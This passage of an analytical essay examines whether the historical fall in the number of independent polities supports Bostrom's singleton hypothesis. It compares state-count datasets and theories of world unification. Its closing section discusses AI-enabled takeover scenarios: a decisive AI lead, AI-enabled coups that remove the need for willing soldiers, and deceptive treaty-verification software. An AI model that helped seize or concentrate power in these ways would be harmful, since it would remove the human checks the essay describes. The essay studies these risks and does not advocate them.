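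China explains much of this. Whenever its core lands were united, it was by far the most populous state. Its share of the world's people fell from 37 percent in 1800 to 21 percent in 1995 because populations elsewhere grew faster. The effective number can rise in this way without any state breaking up. In 1975, the effective number was 10 by economic output, compared with 14 by population and 21 by area. Historians can't estimate output well enough to say whether the number by output has fallen over the centuries.

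Much of the historical growth in territory also came from land with few people on it. Sargon of Akkad, who built one of the first empires, claimed the desert between Mesopotamia and Syria. The Mongols spread across the steppe, and the British Empire owed its record size partly to the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. Almost no such land is left to claim, so, as Taagepera notes, a polity can now set a new record only by conquering or merging with others. He was therefore unsure whether polities could keep growing at all, even though he based his curves on the assumption that they will.

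The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, commenting on the 2024 book, says it lacks a discussion of the norm against conquest that took hold after 1945. He observes that no large state has grown substantially since then, apart from a few mergers, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions.

### How many states were there in 1820?

Even for the last two centuries, the direction of the trend depends on what counts as a state. International relations scholars have long used a list from the Correlates of War Project, which compiles data on wars and states. Its *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) counts a state before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. Just 23 states qualified in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas.

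Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, dropped the diplomatic requirement and counted many more states, with 134 in 1816. The number fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century through conquest and unification, reached its minimum in 1912, and has grown since 1945. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2022), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, use these data and count 125 states in 1820, 54 on the eve of the First World War and more than 190 now.

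This version required a population of at least 100,000. The next version, described in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020), lowered the threshold to 10,000. Together with more thorough research, this change raised the number of states that had existed at some point since 1816 from 363 to 482. The additions include Buleleng on the island of Bali, Ijebu in what is now Nigeria, and the free city of Frankfurt. Nine of the small German states added have the same end date, 18 August 1866, when they joined the alliance that became Prussia's North German Confederation.

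In *Before Colonization* (2025), Butcher and Griffiths conclude that there were more states in 1825 than there are today, and that European colonialism then destroyed a great many of them. A review in the *Asian Review of Books* quotes their estimate of about 219 states in 1820, compared with 193 to 196 now.

| Minimum requirements for a state | States in 1820 | Change to about 195 today |
|---|---|---|
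| More than 500,000 people, missions with Britain and France | 23 | More than eightfold rise |
| 100,000 people | 125 | Rise of about half |
| 10,000 people | about 219 | Fall of about a tenth |

None of these lists continues Carneiro's series, because he counted any self-governing village and they include only units big enough to resemble modern states. By his definition, there were far more than 219 polities in 1820, and the number has since fallen by much more than a tenth. The trend also depends on the starting date. The *Asian Review of Books* notes that a South Asian count beginning earlier would have shown a sharp rise in the eighteenth century, as the Mughal Empire retreated.

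The broad and narrow lists converge around the First World War, and the number of states has clearly risen since the Second. *UN Member States on the Record* gives 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members today. Dozens of the later members were newly independent states, but the comparison exaggerates the increase because many existing states also joined late, including Sweden in 1946, Japan in 1956 and Switzerland in 2002. India, on the other hand, was a founding member two years before its independence.

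Mergers between states have been rare. The United Nations membership record lists the mergers of Egypt with Syria in 1958 and Tanganyika with Zanzibar in 1964, and the unifications of Yemen and Germany in 1990. Syria left its union after three years. Membership growth has also nearly stopped. South Sudan, which joined in 2011, is still the newest member.

### Larger markets without larger states

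The number of states rose after 1945, when trade grew even faster than in the nineteenth century. This is puzzling if the nineteenth century's falling transport costs helped to make states larger and fewer. Trade was about 2 percent of world output in 1820, 8 percent a century later and more than 20 percent by 2010. In Gancia and colleagues' explanation, borders obstruct trade because each country has its own regulations, so borders become more costly as opportunities for trade grow. One way to remove them is to form larger countries, by agreement or by conquest. But people in a large country have to share the same schools and welfare programmes, even though regions would prefer different ones.

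This mismatch gets worse as countries grow. Eventually a second level of government becomes worthwhile, in the form of an international union that sets common rules for trade and leaves other services to its members. Small countries can then reach a large market, and great powers gain less from holding colonies. In data since 1870, Gancia and colleagues find that growing trade went with territorial expansion before such unions existed and with territorial contraction afterwards.

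Trade is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The colonial empires also broke up because their subjects resisted them and because the Second World War had exhausted the European powers. But the model shows how economic integration could keep advancing while the number of states rose. Integration could even lead to a worldwide union that regulated trade among hundreds of self-governing countries. Such a union would not show up in a count of polities like Carneiro's.

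## How far does the trend support the prediction of a singleton?

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) proposed the "singleton hypothesis" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. Part of his case is the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to multinational organizations, regional alliances and institutions of international governance. He argues that extending this trend points to a singleton.

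Carneiro counted independent polities, while Bostrom looks at the highest level at which people organize themselves. For most of the past three thousand years, the number of polities fell as the highest level of organization rose, because a new empire added a level and removed polities. But since 1945, the number of states and the number of international organizations have both grown. Decolonization therefore counts against Carneiro's forecast but hardly affects Bostrom's.

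Bostrom's version has its own weakness, which is that the sequence has not clearly moved beyond the state if each new level must have real power over the one below. A nation state can tax its citizens and punish them for disobeying, but the United Nations can't tax anyone and borrows its troops from its members. Yet a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

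Bostrom's other reasons for expecting a singleton do not depend on the historical trend. Whoever first made a breakthrough in AI, or in molecular nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom), might gain a decisive lead and use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control could help a singleton to form and then to suppress opposition indefinitely, though cryptography could make central control harder. He also suggests that some problems, such as arms races, may be insoluble while many independent powers exist, and that political support for a singleton could grow as those problems worsened. A catastrophe could speed this up, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

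Bostrom doesn't say how much of his confidence comes from the trend and how much from technology. He also gives no date, so Taagepera's late projections don't contradict his prediction.

### Who cites Carneiro?

Bostrom doesn't mention Carneiro. His only source for the trend is *Nonzero* (2000), a book by the journalist Robert Wright. *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum known for discussion of AI risk, repeats Bostrom's argument and doesn't mention Carneiro either. The entry extends the trend back through the history of life, whereas Bostrom's note starts with hunter-gatherers.

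Wright explains the trend using the game-theory idea of non-zero-sum games, such as trade, in which both sides can gain. According to *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, Fukuyama's review of Wright's book, the book's thesis is that human cultural evolution grew out of biological evolution and should eventually lead to global cooperation. In a 2001 talk summarized by the Carnegie Endowment, Wright pointed to the World Trade Organization and the European Union as encouraging signs, and argued that states would need new means of government as their shared problems grew. But independent countries can trade and sign treaties without merging, so Wright's mechanism is a better reason to expect more international institutions than to expect fewer states.

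In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi also cites Wright rather than Carneiro for the trend. Assadi asks whether people will choose the long-run future or competition will settle it for them, as it did when farming displaced hunting and gathering. A world government is one way to restrain competition, and Assadi accepts that the trend toward higher levels of organization may be a reason to expect one. But Assadi also points to a simpler historical pattern, that no single state has ever ruled the whole world.

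*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), published by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, argues that humanity will probably come under global institutions if it avoids extinction. These institutions would have enough recognized authority to settle disputes and make war between states much less likely. The paper does not rely on Carneiro or Wright. Its evidence is that several theories of international relations predict such institutions. Some realists, who think states mainly seek security, expected nuclear weapons to force states under a common power. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to bind states together.

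Jebari and Adler extrapolate only from the last fifty years. World imports and exports together rose from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022, and international courts and treaties multiplied. They conclude that unification, if it happens, should take centuries rather than millennia. But the number of states also rose during those fifty years, so growing trade is weak evidence that states will merge. Theories about unification also conflict. The realist John Mearsheimer holds that states will keep competing and that the oceans prevent any of them from dominating the globe.

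Wendt and Chase-Dunn do cite Carneiro's count. Wendt calls the fall in the count prima facie evidence of "some kind of developmental process", but he doesn't regard it as decisive. His own theory is that people and groups struggle for recognition as equals with rights, that war becomes too destructive to tolerate, and that only a world state can guarantee recognition to everyone. Chase-Dunn rejects competitive exclusion as the explanation for the decline because it ignores how the causes of political centralization have changed over time.

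| Author | Source for the long trend | What would unify the world |
|---|---|---|
| Wendt | Carneiro | Struggle for recognition and increasingly destructive war |
| Bostrom | Wright | A technological lead, or the need to solve shared problems |
| Assadi | Wright | Agreement, or conquest after uneven growth or a military breakthrough |
| Jebari and Adler | Neither | Nuclear danger, trade, institutions, democracy or the struggle for recognition |

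Any of these mechanisms could work even if the number of polities had never fallen. The count supports them only by showing that people have often united on a larger scale before.

### From a falling count to a singleton

An argument that starts from Carneiro's count and ends with a singleton needs four premises:

1. The number of polities has fallen over the long run.
2. Whatever made it fall is still at work.
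3. Nothing will stop the fall before only one polity is left.
4. A single remaining polity would be a singleton.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose someone is certain that the number fell and gives each of the other three premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is only 51 percent. A singleton could still form in some other way, so this limits only how much the count supports the prediction.

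The long decline in the number of independent polities is well established, but its main cause, the absorption of independent villages, is nearly complete. A steady percentage decline from 150 in 1978 to one in 2300 would have halved the number to about 75 by the early 2020s, but it is about 195.

The pressures that Wright and Wendt describe may still be at work, and some may be stronger than ever, but they differ from the process that produced most of the decline. We can't infer from how fast the Incas conquered coastal valleys how soon the World Trade Organization might turn into a government, if it ever does. New causes can also appear without warning. Assadi imagines someone in AD 600 asking whether one state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were Persia and the Byzantine Empire, and anyone who considered only those two would have missed the rise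 of Islam.

The count can't show whether the decline would stop before reaching one. A curve that levelled off at five great powers would fit Carneiro's figures as well as a curve that fell to one, because the two would be almost identical over the period observed so far.

Better evidence comes from regions that were once largely self-contained. The political scientist David Wilkinson, whose work Chase-Dunn reviews, studied networks of states that fought and allied mainly with one another. Sometimes one state conquered every significant rival in its network, as Rome did. Wilkinson called the result a universal empire and counted about 23. This partly answers Assadi's point that no state has ever ruled the world, since several have ruled almost everything within their reach.

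But Wilkinson's universal empires lasted only about 200 years on average. The periods of several competing states lasted longer, about 380 years on average for the 15 he could date, and the two kinds of order tended to alternate. By his reckoning, the present system of states began with Rome's breakdown in AD 235 and is the longest of all. Chase-Dunn objects that some of these periods were probably contests between two large empires, so systems with many strong states were rarer than Wilkinson thought. Even so, the record suggests that a world state could well form, given enough time, and then break up.

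A temporary world state would fulfill Carneiro's forecast, but it would hardly count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because a singleton must be able to defeat any threat to its existence. Assadi adds that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time in which Earth can support life.

### A world state is not always a singleton

The fourth premise can fail because the world state is too weak. The world state Wendt predicts could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members. It could even let them keep their armies and rely on them to enforce its decisions. Carneiro would have counted this as one polity, since the members would have given up the right to go to war on their own. But if the strongest member could defeat the rest, the world state could not protect its supremacy and so would not be a singleton.

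It can be unclear whether a union counts as one state or many. Assadi is unsure about the United States under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. Congress then had no power to tax, which is one of the powers Bostrom expects of a singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* links the worry that a world government would be weak to Kant's objection that it would be inefficient and soulless. Even a strong government of the whole planet would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition if there were independent space colonies within reach.

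A singleton could also form without any fall in the number of polities. Bostrom does not require a central government, so a world of 195 independent states could qualify. If all advanced societies came to share fundamentally the same values, he would count them together as a single agency. He would do the same if they all adopted a moral code that required them to favour others who followed it, provided the code led them to act together toward common goals.

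Bostrom also imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise stays almost unnoticed. The states under it could keep their borders, but strictly speaking they would no longer be independent, so Carneiro's count would be one.

Such a broad definition makes the singleton hypothesis more likely to come true. It also makes the count less relevant, because several of the outcomes that would confirm the hypothesis do not depend on the number of governments.

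### What AI could change

Even with instant messages, a capital needs people it can trust in distant provinces to read reports, make decisions and carry them out. AI could do much of this work. A government could run copies of one system in every province with the same instructions. Assadi notes that such systems need not age or die, and that it may be possible to reset them if their goals drift. They would be less likely to break away than the local chiefs who served Coosa. This could make a world state last much longer than Wilkinson's universal empires, whose rulers died and whose officials had their own ambitions. But rebels could use AI too, and strong cryptography might hide them from the government.

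AI could also make one country far richer than the others. Assadi cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, when Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. The United States and China each have very roughly 15 percent now, and a similar acceleration in only one of them might raise its share to 95 percent. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that one country might outgrow the rest of the world combined.

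Faster growth makes a head start more valuable. Suppose one country's economy stays two years behind another's. If both grow by 5 percent a year, the leader's economy is about 10 percent larger. If both double every three months, it is 256 times as large.

Britain lost its lead because other countries industrialized within decades. Jebari and Adler point out that even at its height, Britain struggled to impose its will on major powers far from Europe. They argue, in reply to Mearsheimer, that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberweapons have since made distance a much smaller obstacle.

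Wealth might not be enough for conquest anyway. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the South's influence. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 percent of world output might have similar leverage over one with 95 percent. However, if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without first becoming much richer. Whether a singleton forms therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which is hard to judge from the history of villages and empires.

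Rulers have also always depended on soldiers who can refuse to fire, officials who can resign and workers who can strike. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work, allowing a small group, or even one person, to seize control of a country. Their argument does not depend on a historical trend. A coup also leaves the number of polities unchanged, so it would lead to a singleton only if the country went on to dominate the others, although a ruler who no longer needed willing soldiers would find that easier to attempt.

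AI might instead help states remain independent. Rival states often fail to make agreements that would benefit both because neither can be sure the other will keep its word. Assadi discusses the possibility that they could jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, or that advanced AI systems could prove their intentions by showing each other their code. If this worked, states could end arms races without a common government, and one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a singleton would be weaker. An agreement that bound every state on every important question might count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, but the states would still exist.

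Such machines would be hard to trust. In 2015 a programming contest run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative asked entrants to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked sound to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have used it to get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Assadi also doubts that AI systems built like today's could easily interpret one another's code.

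The case that AI will bring unification forward by centuries therefore depends on one power gaining a lead that the others can't close or deter it from using. The number of polities could then fall from 195 to one within a few years, without intermediate stages. If several powers developed similar AI at about the same time, or if defence became easier than attack, today's states might survive for much longer than Carneiro expected. Past rates of decline are a poor guide in both cases. They would be useful if unification came through decades of mergers and annexations, which would show up in the count well before the end. A takeover based on a sudden technological lead might not show up until it was nearly complete.
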